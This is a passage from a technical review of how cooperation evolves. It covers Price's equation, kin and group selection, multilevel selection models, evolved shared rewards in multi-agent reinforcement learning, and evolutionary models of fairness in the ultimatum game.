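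These numbers depend on how the variation in the population divides up. Going from no cooperators to all cooperators raises a group's average fitness by b − c, which is 4. Within any group, cooperators trail free-riders by c, which is 1. If V_B is the variance of p between groups and V_W is the average variance within them, cooperation spreads when

(b − c)V_B > cV_W.

Here V_B is 0.09 and V_W is 0.16. Distributing the same ten cooperators differently changes the result:

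| Cooperators in the two groups | Between groups | Within groups | Total | Cooperators in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 47.9% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.16 | −0.21 | −0.05 | 49.6% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 51.7% |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 58.3% |

Price's equation holds for any population, but it gives the change only over the generation whose fitness values go into it. Suppose the descendants of the groups with eight and two cooperators never mix, and each new group starts with its parent group's final mix of cooperators and free-riders. The overall share of cooperators then peaks at 59% after eight generations, returns to 50% after seventeen, and keeps falling. By that point, nearly all groups descend from the more cooperative one, and free-riders are taking over inside them.

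Van Veelen and colleagues compare the Price equation to the old joke that a football team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner agrees that the equation makes no predictions, but replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly this. He considers the equation useful because it defines selection in a way that applies to every model.

### The same total from relatedness

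Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. If we measure relatedness between an agent and the average of its group, including itself, r is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example, r is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. Then rb − c = 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8, and multiplying by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.20.

Measuring relatedness only to the other nine members also gives a result of about 0.8. In that case r is 0.29, the benefit to the others is 4.5 and the net cost is 0.5, so the calculation is 0.29 × 4.5 − 0.5.

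The agreement follows from simple algebra. If V is the total variance, V_B + V_W, then

(b − c)V_B − cV_W = bV_B − cV = (rb − c)V.

Group selection and kin selection methods divide the same covariance between trait and fitness in different ways. The group version separates differences between groups from differences within them. The kin version separates the effect of an agent's own trait on its fitness from the effect of its partners' traits. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) claims that the two are "mathematically identical", so that increasing the proportion of variance between groups is the same as increasing relatedness.

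### The argument over group selection

In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often explained traits by saying they were good for the species. V. C. Wynne-Edwards gave a more explicit account in 1962, arguing that groups whose members bred as fast as possible would exhaust their food and die out, while groups that bred more slowly would survive. Players in Harvest face a similar problem when they decide whether to leave apples on the trees.

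George Williams argued in 1966 that biologists should not call a trait a group adaptation if selection on individuals explains it more simply. John Maynard Smith's models showed that Wynne-Edwards's kind of group selection needs very restrictive conditions. In 1976 he found that it fails if each group sends out more than one successful migrant. A free-rider that enters a cooperative group eventually turns it selfish, so selfishness spreads if each selfish group converts more than one other before it dies out. Field studies also found that animals bred at the rate that maximised their own lifetime reproduction.

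In the 1970s, David Sloan Wilson and others developed a different kind of model, in which individuals spend part of their lives interacting in small, temporary groups called trait groups. Their offspring then join a common pool from which new groups form. Groups with more cooperators contribute more offspring to the pool, and no group has to die out.

Trait groups still have to differ enough for cooperation to spread. If groups of ten form at random from a pool with equal numbers of cooperators and free-riders, V_B is only 0.025 and r is 0.1, so cooperation declines when b = 5 and c = 1. For random groups of size n in a large population, r is 1/n, so cooperation spreads only if a cooperator's own share of the benefit, b/n, exceeds its cost, c.

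If a cooperator created 15 instead of 5, it would get back 1.5 for the 1 it gave up. Cooperation would then spread even in random groups, with a between-group term of 0.35 and a within-group term of −0.225. West and colleagues object to calling this group selection overcoming individual selection, because the behaviour directly benefits the individual performing it. They also prefer kin selection models because these are usually easier to build and to test in the field, and they warn that the success of trait-group models does not support Wynne-Edwards's theory.

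In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) distinguishes selection among groups from adaptation of groups. Groups appear designed to maximise their own fitness only if something almost eliminates selection within them, such as clonal reproduction or strict suppression of competition. In the group with eight cooperators, the between-group advantage does not stop free-riders from becoming more common.

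In 2010, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson criticized the kin selection side of the equivalence. They questioned how often Hamilton's rule holds and argued that inclusive fitness calculations need special assumptions, such as weak selection and additive effects. When these assumptions hold, they said, an ordinary model of natural selection gives the same answer without the concept of inclusive fitness. Defenders of inclusive fitness theory replied that the assumptions belong to particular models, not to the theory, and that the theory has made successful predictions, for instance about the sex ratios of social insects. The two-group example can't be used to settle this dispute, because its effects are additive.

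### Does an equal total mean an equal cause?

Philosophers such as Samir Okasha have raised another problem. Two methods can agree on the total change and still attribute it to different causes.

Suppose better eyesight adds 1 to its owner's fitness and affects nobody else. If eight members of one group and two members of the other have it, the first group has higher average fitness only because more of its members see well. The between-group term in Price's equation is therefore positive, even though group membership doesn't affect anyone's fitness.

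Contextual analysis avoids this by asking how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. Applied to the same two groups, the methods give these results:

| Trait | Method | Part due to groups | Part due to individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Price's equation | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Cooperation | Contextual analysis | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
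| Eyesight | Price's equation | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Eyesight | Contextual analysis | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For cooperation, the contextual figures are the two parts of Hamilton's rule, rbV and −cV.

Contextual analysis has difficult cases too. Suppose every group has only enough food for the same fixed number of offspring. Price's equation then gives no selection between groups. But an agent with good eyesight does better among neighbours who see badly, and contextual analysis treats this as a group effect. Which method describes the causes better depends on how the population works, and neither calculation can show that.

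This more cautious position is now common. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed whether group and kin selection are equivalent. Twelve affirmed the equivalence without reservation, and three rejected it. The other 53 either limited what the mathematical equivalence explains or treated it as dependent on the case. One author classified all the studies, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

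### Groups that grow and split

The calculations so far take the differences between groups as given. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, instead modelled a population whose groups grow, split and die out. There are G groups, each with at most N members. A cooperator pays c, and the other members of its group share a benefit b. The process repeats these steps:

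1. One individual in the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff.
2. The offspring joins its parent's group or, with a small probability λ, moves to another.
3. If the group is now too large, it splits in two with a small probability q, and a random group dies to make room. Otherwise a random member of the group dies.

Traulsen and Nowak assumed that payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, and that splitting and migration are so rare that each group becomes all cooperators or all free-riders between these events. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a mutant that makes no difference to payoffs.

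Without migration, this takeover happens in two stages. The cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group, where free-riders always lead by c + b/(N − 1). Their group must then take over the population, and here cooperative groups lead by b − c. In this type of process, a small constant lead matters in proportion to the number of competitors minus one. Cooperation is therefore favourable when

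(b − c)(G − 1) > [c + b/(N − 1)](N − 1),

which simplifies to b/c > 1 + N/(G − 2). If groups are large and numerous, the condition with migration is approximately

b/c > 1 + N/G + λ/q.

For groups of five, this gives the following minimum ratios of benefit to cost:

| λ/q | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.05 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation in the first two rows but not in the last. Groups of five are small for this approximation. With ten groups and no migration, for example, the formula with G − 2 gives a minimum b/c of 1.63 instead of 1.5. Larger groups make cooperation harder, and ten groups of fifty would need a ratio of about 6. Migration also makes it harder, because a free-rider that enters a cooperative group is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that enters a selfish one.

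Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection was the right interpretation of their model, and invited others to derive the result using kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) did so in *Group selection and kin selection* and got exactly the same condition. Relatedness within groups is 1 in this model, because all members of a group descend from a single ancestor by the time groups split or exchange migrants.

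They also analysed a more typical life cycle, in which all adults reproduce at once and then die. The condition has the same form, with λ/q replaced by 2Nλ. Relatedness is about 1 − (N − 1)(1/G + 2λ). For a hundred groups of five with 1% migration, relatedness is 0.88 and b/c has to exceed 1.15.

Lehmann and colleagues explain that helping does so well in both models because each new group displaces a group from anywhere in the population. Helpers therefore largely avoid competition among relatives, which can cancel the benefits of helping when dispersal is limited.

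### When groups compete with their neighbours

Akdeniz and van Veelen found in *The cancellation effect at the group level* (2020) that this cancellation can also affect whole groups. They note that earlier models, including Traulsen and Nowak's, let every group compete equally with every other. If groups compete locally instead, a successful cooperative group often replaces another cooperative group, which does not increase cooperation.

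Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models of the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, made the problem harder still by having groups, as well as individuals, play a prisoner's dilemma. They placed 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals on a ring. Each individual inherits a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and plays with everyone in its group. Each group plays against its two neighbours, using its average level of cooperation as its strategy, and its payoff is 2.5 times its neighbours' average cooperation minus its own. Selfish individuals therefore do better than their more cooperative groupmates, and selfish groups do better than cooperative groups with the same neighbours.

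When a group splits, one half stays in place and the other replaces a neighbouring group. When high-payoff groups split and replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared, even without selection inside groups. Cooperation could persist if they instead replaced the neighbour with the lower payoff.

A simple case helps explain the difference. Suppose that a long row of fully cooperative groups borders a long row of fully selfish ones:

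| Group that splits | Its payoff | Replaces a random neighbour | Replaces its worse neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, inside its row | 1.5 | no change | no change |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 | cooperation gains a group half the time | cooperation gains a group |
| Selfish, at the border | 1.25 | cooperation loses a group half the time | no change |
| Selfish, inside its row | 0 | no change | no change |

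When a group that splits replaces a random neighbour, cooperation declines because the selfish border group has a higher payoff than the cooperative one and so splits more often. If a group replaces its lower-payoff neighbour instead, the selfish border group replaces another selfish group. The cooperative border group still replaces a selfish group, because its other neighbour is a cooperative group with a higher payoff of 1.5.

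This also explains why, without selection inside groups, cooperation did best when the group to split was chosen completely at random. Strongly favouring high-payoff groups mostly picks groups inside the cooperative row, where splitting changes nothing. When selection inside groups was relatively strong and splitting produced little variation, a moderate preference for high-payoff groups worked better.

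Ispolatov and colleagues also tried removing low-payoff groups and filling each gap with half of the better neighbouring group. Cooperation again persisted, though usually at a somewhat lower level, and purely random removal worked best. In both versions, cooperation required selection between neighbouring groups but not selection across the whole ring.

The results carried over to a 50 × 50 grid with a higher benefit of 4.5. Average cooperation was 0.59, or 0.51 when selection inside groups was twice as strong. However, groups in these runs split very unevenly, so individuals with similar levels of cooperation tended to end up in the same half far more than if each had been assigned by coin toss. With coin-toss splitting on the ring, cooperation survived weak selection inside groups, but at a lower level.

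### How groups stay different

Group selection can support cooperation only if the population keeps producing differences between groups, because selection reduces them. Free-riders gradually replace cooperators within mixed groups, and successful groups replace the others until most groups share the same recent ancestors. Mutation also introduces free-riders into groups that had none.

Founding each group with only a few individuals is an effective way to create new differences between groups. If k random individuals from a large population found each group, r is 1/k before selection acts within the group. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation then spreads if groups have fewer than five founders. The simulations in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* relied on this effect, since some small new groups contained only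 cooperators by chance. In an infinitely large population, every group would contain at least a few of the faster-growing free-riders.

When cooperation greatly harms the cooperator, groups may have to start with extremely few members for competition between them to outweigh free-riding. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* applies Price's equation to cooperators that die when they help. Their gain between groups exceeded their loss within groups only when groups were founded by fewer than about 1.5 individuals on average.

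Splitting a group can also separate cooperators from free-riders, but random splits do this well only when groups are small. If two cooperators and two free-riders split into random pairs, the chance that they separate completely is one in three. With five of each splitting randomly into two groups of five, the chance is below 1%.

The extinction of selfish groups helps cooperation by making room for offshoots of cooperative groups, but it does not create new variation between groups. Such variation can arise if a few founders resettle the empty places, but if many migrants from different groups arrive together, the new groups will all resemble the population average.

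Migration between existing groups also makes them more alike. In the two-group example, suppose random members of the whole population replace a fraction μ of each group before the agents interact. This multiplies V_B by (1 − μ)². Cooperation stops spreading once μ exceeds about a quarter, because V_B then falls below 0.05.

Simulated agents often mix heavily between groups. Under Wang and colleagues' random matching, groups lasted for only one episode, so they couldn't build up differences over generations. Assortative matching creates differences between groups, while a shared reward network removes the differences in reward within a group that selection could otherwise act on.

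## What changes when group members share one evolved reward?

Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks differed from their individual ones in two ways: all five players learned from the same network, and that network's fitness was the group's return. A simpler game helps show what effect each change could have.

### Sharing and scoring in a simple game

In the public goods game with a pool that triples, each of five players can contribute one unit, which returns 0.6 to everyone. Suppose that half the reward networks in a large population teach players to contribute and the other half teach them not to. With random groups, the expected scores are as follows:

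| Reward networks | Score | Cooperative network | Selfish network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Own return | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Separate | Group return | 6 | 4 |
| Shared | Average return per player | 2 | 0 |
| Shared | Group return | 10 | 0 |

The selfish network wins only in the first row. Wang and colleagues tested the combinations in the first and last rows.

When all five players carry the same reward network, relatedness within the group is 1 with respect to the reward, so every benefit goes to a carrier of that network. The group's return is then five times the carriers' average return, and both scores rank the networks in the same order. Wang and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their design. Because a shared network's score already reflects the whole group's success, the Cleanup and Harvest experiment cannot separate the effect of sharing from the effect of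 group-level fitness.

### Two missing conditions

Researchers could separate the two changes by giving each player its own reward network but scoring each network by its group's return. In theory, cooperation would still evolve in the simple game. A contribution adds 3 to the group's return and takes 1 from the contributor, so the cooperative network would score 2 higher whatever the mix of networks.

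Selection would be less precise, however, because each network's score also depends on what its four groupmates do. With equal numbers of both networks, the groupmates' choices make the group's return vary with a standard deviation of 2, as large as the lead. Averaging over a thousand episodes reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06. If separate networks with group scores still failed in Cleanup, sharing would have to help in some other way, for example by helping players coordinate.

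The other missing condition would place one rare selfish network in a group whose other four players have a cooperative one. In the simple game, the selfish player gets 2.4 and its groupmates get 1.4, while players in fully cooperative groups get 2. The selfish network would therefore spread if it were scored by its carrier's own return, but disappear if it were scored by the group's return, which would be 8 instead of 10. A cooperative reward that evolved under sharing may be unable to resist free-riders once players can have different rewards.

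Contributing can spread even when sharing is incomplete. Suppose each player has a probability ε of receiving a random network instead of the group's, and networks are scored by their carriers' own returns. Relatedness is then (1 − ε)². A contributor loses 0.4 and the other four players gain 2.4 between them, so contributing spreads if relatedness exceeds one sixth. Even with ε = 0.5, relatedness is 0.25, which is above that threshold.

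### Identical and mixed robot teams

The closest experiment to cross both factors is reported in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009). It used simulated robots that, like those in the test of Hamilton's rule, inherited their behaviour and did not learn. Teams of ten robots pushed tokens to one wall of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large one took at least two.

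Members of identical teams all had the same genome, while members of mixed teams were no more alike than random robots from the population. Robots reproduced in proportion to either their own points or their team's total. There were three tasks:

- In individual foraging, there were only small tokens, and each gave 1 point to the robot that delivered it.
- In cooperative foraging, there were four large tokens, and each gave 1 point to every member of the team, whether or not it had helped.
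- In altruistic foraging, there were six small and four large tokens with the same points as before. Robots that moved large tokens fell behind teammates that collected small ones.

Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, with 20 runs for every combination. Waibel and colleagues then tested the best team from each run 1,000 times. The table ranks team performance within each task:

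| Team | Selection | Individual task | Cooperative task | Altruistic task | Tokens favoured in altruistic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Individual | Middle | Higher | Higher | Large |
| Identical | Team | Middle | Higher | Higher | Large |
| Mixed | Individual | Highest | Lower | Lower | Small |
| Mixed | Team | Lowest | Lower | Lower | Large |

In identical teams, the level of selection made no significant difference in any task. The analysis of shared rewards predicts this, because a genome's total chance of reproducing is the same whether its ten carriers compete separately or as a team.

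Mixed teams under team selection are the closest equivalent to separate reward networks scored by group return. They collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones, so team selection favoured cooperation. But in the altruistic task they performed no better overall than mixed teams under individual selection, and in the individual task they performed worse. Waibel and colleagues attribute this to inefficient selection, because good genomes could end up in bad teams and bad genomes in good ones.

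Identical teams also had an advantage unrelated to free-riding. In the cooperative task, their best scores were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams. Part of the gap remained after Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes tested and gave points only to the robots that moved a token. They suggest that robots evolve coordination more easily with copies of themselves than with nine different partners who change every generation. Shared reward networks could have a similar advantage in Cleanup, but group returns alone are not enough to tell.

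Another experiment, with mixed teams evolving under individual selection in the altruistic task, changed the scoring after 300 generations. At first, each large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved it. After the change, the same 10 points were shared by the whole team, 1 to each robot. By generation 500, the robots had switched from favouring large tokens to favouring small ones, and team performance had fallen. They still moved some large tokens, probably because their simple neural networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

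### Separate rewards and a team score in capture the flag

Deep reinforcement learning agents have each evolved their own reward under a team score, but in a game where teammates win or lose together. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019) describes training 30 agents to play capture the flag. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

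Agents learned nothing when their only reward was the final result, so Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, getting tagged or having a teammate capture a flag. Population-based training adjusted the size of these rewards to increase the agent's team's chance of winning.

Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for opponents capturing a flag doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often towards the end of training. In a test without opponents, pairs of agents with evolved rewards captured 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for otherwise identical agents that used the game's standard points as their reward.

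These results do not show that selection can create concern for teammates, because Jaderberg and colleagues made all rewards for a teammate's successes positive at the start. Mutations only raised or lowered a reward by 20%, so evolution could change its size but not its sign.

The team score also has to be divided between teammates. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent an Elo rating, a measure of skill from chess, and assumed that a team's strength was the sum of its members' ratings. Since agents played with many different teammates, the ratings could separate their contributions. To select between two agents, the algorithm estimated how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If the agents were rated 1,100 and 1,000, the higher-rated agent's team would have a 76% chance of winning.

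In training matches, the two teammates were always different agents, so teams of identical agents existed only in this calculation. Adding ratings also does not account for how well skills fit together. A good defender may be much more useful alongside an attacker than alongside another defender, and a single rating cannot represent both cases.

### Sharing part of a controller

Group members can also share some inherited parts while differing in others. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) simulated groups of up to 50 agents, each controlled by a neural network. All members of a group had the same input and output weights, biases and time constants, but the 1,600 connections between hidden units could differ between agents. Group members also shared a mutation operator, a second network that influenced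 how these connections changed when an agent reproduced.

Agents could gain energy by grazing, but only if they moved more slowly than the group average. They could also take some energy from richer agents by overlapping with them, but this created no new energy. If everyone moved at the same speed, nobody could graze, so a group whose members all behaved alike could not live on grazing.

Selection worked at two levels. Within a group, agents reproduced after their energy stayed above a threshold for long enough and died after it stayed below a lower one. Between groups, an evolutionary algorithm changed only the shared parts, favouring groups with a high net energy intake and long-lived members.

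Over 2,000 generations, energy transfers increased even though they did not count toward the group's score. In a longer test of the evolved model, agents switched between relying on grazing and on transfers, but the proportion in each role became fairly stable. Agents could therefore take different roles while sharing much of their controller.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also removed parts of the evolved system. Random mutations worked nearly as well as the evolved mutation operator, but groups with a random shared controller gained almost no net energy. The evolved controller therefore mattered, but the study did not test whether agents had to share it, because there were no groups whose members inherited these parts separately. Each group also had five immortal founders, so it could not die out. The agents did not learn, and they shared a controller rather than a reward, so the model provides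 only indirect evidence about shared rewards.

### Credit between rewards and policies

Wang and colleagues paired reward networks and policy networks at random, so the credit each network receives is a noisy measure of its quality. A good reward network may be paired with five poor policies, and a policy's return depends partly on its reward network.

The problem is worse because a new reward network is drawn for every episode. With about 50 networks, a policy learns from any particular one in only about 2% of its episodes, so its behaviour mostly reflects what it learned under the others. A network that rewards selfish behaviour could get a high score because its players had already learned to clean under other networks. Training policies to cooperate would then be a public good among the reward networks, even though no two are used in the same episode.

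The simple game avoids this problem by assuming that players always behave as their current reward would train them to. In the real experiment, a policy could use its last intrinsic reward to infer what kind of reward network it had, and clean only when cleaning was likely to be rewarding. That would partly restore the link between a reward network and its score, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether policies did this.

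Keeping a reward network with the same policies for many episodes would make it easier to assign credit, but the network might then work only with those policies, which Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Less variety and the need for enforcement

Players with the same reward can still divide the work in Cleanup because they have separate policies, but none can find cleaning more rewarding than the others do. Sharing a reward also reduces the number of variants that evolution can test at once. In robot experiments by Waibel and colleagues, 100 teams of genetically identical robots contained 100 genomes, while 100 mixed teams contained 1,000. The extra genomes helped mixed teams in the individual task, but their advantage disappeared when both populations had the same number of genomes. None of the tasks benefited from specialisation, so the results may understate the disadvantage of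 using teams of identical robots.

Rewards can also overlap only partly, as in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, which weights rewards by genetic similarity. If two players share three of four genes, and cooperating gives the partner a benefit b = 3 at a cost c = 1 to the cooperator, then cooperating adds 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 to a player's reward whatever its partner does, so this pair no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma.

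Full sharing also requires something that gives every group member the same reward. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the training program does this, and players cannot refuse it. They suggest two natural parallels. Bacteria can pick up plasmids, small pieces of DNA, from their neighbours, and people can adopt a cultural norm that spreads because groups with that norm do well. Neither process guarantees that every member of a group has the same reward.

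In the public goods game, cooperation can survive if half the players, chosen at random, don't use the shared reward. It is much more vulnerable if the selfish players are the ones who don't use it. A selfish network that was never grouped with other selfish networks would keep getting 2.4 among cooperators, instead of the 0 it gets when the whole group has to share that network.

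## Does selection produce a preference for fairness?

A reward can depend on how an agent's payoff compares with other players' payoffs without valuing their success. In Cleanup and Harvest, Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks did as well as a hand-designed reward for inequity aversion, a preference that lowers utility when payoffs are unequal. Economists proposed this preference to explain how people behave in experiments such as the ultimatum game.

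In the ultimatum game, two players divide a sum of money. The proposer offers the responder a share, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer offers as little as possible. But *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) summarises experiments from different countries in which most proposers offered 40–50% of the sum, and about half of the responders rejected offers below 30%.

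### A reputation for refusing low offers

Nowak and colleagues let behaviour itself evolve. Each individual inherits a number p, the share it offers as proposer, and a number q, the smallest share it accepts as responder. In a simplified version, both numbers can take only a high or a low value. If these values are 0.4 and 0.1, and each pair plays once in each role, the player in each row earns:

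| Player | Selfish partner | Tolerant partner | Fair partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (offers 0.1, accepts 0.1) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Tolerant (offers 0.4, accepts 0.1) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair (offers 0.4, rejects 0.1) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Selfish mutants cannot invade a fair population, where they earn 0.4 instead of 1. But tolerant players do as well as fair ones while everyone makes high offers, because no offer is low enough for fair players to reject. The tolerant players' share can therefore grow by chance. Once tolerant players are common, selfish players exploit them and take over.

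Information about past deals prevents this. Suppose generous proposers sometimes find out who accepts low offers, and offer those responders 0.1 less on average. When a fair player meets a tolerant one, the fair player now earns 1.1 and the tolerant one 0.9, so selection removes tolerant players from a fair population. A mostly selfish population can still stay that way.

In the full model, 100 individuals could have any values of p and q, and each played about 50 rounds per generation in each role. Without information about past deals, offers and demands evolved to near zero. Nowak and colleagues then let a fraction of the population learn of each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their own p and the lowest share they knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally tested a responder with a slightly lower offer. As the informed fraction increased, offers and demands approached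 one half, even though the same two players did not have to meet twice.

The equal split also depends on excluding individuals that demand more as responders than they keep as proposers, as Nowak and colleagues did. Without this restriction, well-informed proposers would end up offering almost everything, because responders would effectively determine the split.

### Fairness from chance and mutation

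*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) showed that fair behaviour can evolve without reputations if chance plays a large enough role. In its model, each of 100 individuals plays all the others. At each step a random individual dies, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to supply the replacement. Sometimes the replacement is a mutant with a random offer p and a random minimum acceptable offer q, both between 0 and 1.

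Suppose one strategy offers 0.4 and accepts nothing less, while another does the same with 0.3. Two players with the same strategy earn 1 each over both roles. In a mixed pair, only the offer of 0.4 is accepted, so the fairer player earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.4. A single fair mutant therefore does badly, because the residents earn 1 from each other. But if the fairer strategy grows past 40% of the population by chance, it has the higher average payoff. The less fair strategy has to pass 60% to gain the same advantage. When selection is weak, strategies often cross these thresholds by chance, which favours the fairer strategy because its threshold is lower.

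A higher offer, up to one half, beats more rivals but by a smaller margin. Rand and colleagues calculate that with weak selection and rare mutation, the most common strategy is to offer and demand one third. With frequent mutation, responders' demands vary more, so players do better by offering more than they themselves demand. When 3% of replacements are mutants, the most common strategy is to offer 0.4 and demand 0.2. With suitable selection strengths and mutation rates, the simulated averages matched those in human experiments.

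Competition between groups does not favor fairness in this game. Rand and colleagues point out that a group whose members make and accept minimal offers has the same average payoff as a fair group, since offers only divide a fixed sum.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, attribute much of the evolved fairness to how the model handles mutation. Mutation replaces offers and demands with random values between 0 and 1, which average one half, so most mutations raise offers and demands when they are low. When they limited mutations to changes of at most 0.1 in either direction, offers and demands fell considerably. Weaker selection raises them again, but this is not strong evidence for the model. Both average one half without selection, so some strength of selection will produce almost any lower average.

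Akdeniz and van Veelen also looked at how demands are distributed. If rejecting offers only ever reduces fitness, low demands should be more common than high ones. But in data pooled from eight experiments, more people demanded between 25% and 50% than demanded less than 25%. They conclude that rejection must have brought some benefit, as it does in Nowak and colleagues' model. But Rand and colleagues report that the most common strategy in their simulations made a positive demand when selection was not too strong.

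### A taste for rejecting unfair offers

In both models, individuals inherit behaviour and have no preferences. A fair offer could come from a concern for equality or from fear of rejection, and these models do not distinguish between the two.

In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) let preferences evolve. In their game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of 2, offering the other either an equal split or a small amount ε. Selfish players accept either offer. Vengeful players reject the small one because doing so gives them extra utility, though this utility does not count towards fitness. As proposers, both types try to earn as much as possible. Nobody can tell who is vengeful, but everyone knows how many vengeful players there are.

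Suppose that ε is 0.1 and a group of ten has two vengeful members. Everyone plays everyone else once in each role. With so few vengeful players, all proposers make the low offer:

| Type | Earned as proposer | Earned as responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 7 × 1.9 = 13.3 | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 14.2 |
| Vengeful | 8 × 1.9 = 15.2 | 0 | 15.2 |

A vengeful player gives up 0.9 by rejecting nine offers. But because it never makes an offer to itself, it meets one more accepting responder than a selfish player does, which is worth 1.9. Rejection spreads here as spite. Relatedness between random partners in a group of ten is −1/9, so selection favors harming a partner if the partner loses more than nine times what the player loses, and here the partner loses 19 times as much.

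Once six of the ten are vengeful, all proposers offer an equal split and everyone earns 18. Vengeful players then have nothing to reject, and selection no longer favours them over selfish ones. If their number drifts too low, some proposers start making low offers again and selection restores the vengeful type.

Vengeful players have this advantage only in groups with fewer than 2/ε members (20 in the example). In other words, rejecting an offer gives an advantage only if the offer is less than 1/N of the total, where N is the size of the group. A population of any size can meet this condition if individuals interact in small groups. Huck and Oechssler proved that if such groups split before they reach 2/ε members and mutation is very rare, proposers almost always make fair offers in the long run. However, this mechanism can explain why people reject offers of 30% only if groups have no more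 than three members.

Huck and Oechssler stress that proposers in their model offer equal splits because they fear rejection, not because they value fairness. That fear would not produce equal splits in the dictator game, where the other player has to accept whatever the first player decides. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, studied individuals who play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game with the same social preferences. A strong preference for reciprocity evolved, but little interest in equality for its own sake. According to Gueth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, which preferences are stable depends on the mix of games that individuals play.

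### Being behind and being ahead

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula for inequity aversion in 1999. If n players earn x₁ to xₙ, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The weight α applies when the player is behind others, and β applies when it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

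In an ultimatum game over a sum of 1, a responder who accepts a share s below one half gets s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives zero, so the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is one third if α = 1. The weight β does not affect this decision, but in a dictator game, where the partner cannot reject, a player shares equally if β is above one half.

Equal sharing of a fixed sum does not increase the total, but inequity aversion can also support cooperation. Suppose four players have one unit each, and every unit contributed to a common pool returns 0.4 to each of them. Contributing a unit therefore costs a player 0.6 but gives the group 1.6. If the other three contribute, the fourth has this choice:

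| Choice | Own payoff | Payoff of each other player | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Keep the unit | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 − β |

The player contributes only if β is at least 0.6. The threshold is the same if the player considers keeping only part of the unit, because the extra payoff and the lead over the others shrink in proportion. All four players will therefore contribute fully only if each has a β of at least 0.6. Even then they may not, because nobody wants to be the only contributor.

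A single selfish player can undo this cooperation. If one player never contributes, each of the other three gets 1.2 − α/3 when all three contribute, and would get 1.8 − 2β/3 by being the only one of them to stop. They continue only if 2β − α is at least 1.8. If α is at least as large as β, this requires β to be at least 1.8, and a player with β above 1 would rather destroy its own money than stay ahead of everyone else.

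Players can also respond by punishing others. With α = 5, a contributor who is behind one free-rider gains utility by paying to fine the free-rider if the fine takes away more than 3.6 times what it costs the contributor. A dislike of being behind can therefore lead players to punish others, even if it does not lead them to contribute.

### Inequity aversion in deep reinforcement learners

In 2018, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this preference to deep reinforcement learners in Cleanup and Harvest. The penalties compared fading records of recent points, like those that Wang and colleagues used. Agents could see everyone's record and could fine each other. Hughes and colleagues chose the weights by hand and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05:

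| Agents dislike | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Being ahead | Large gain, if enough agents share the preference | Small gain |
| Being behind | No gain | Large gain, even with one such agent in five |

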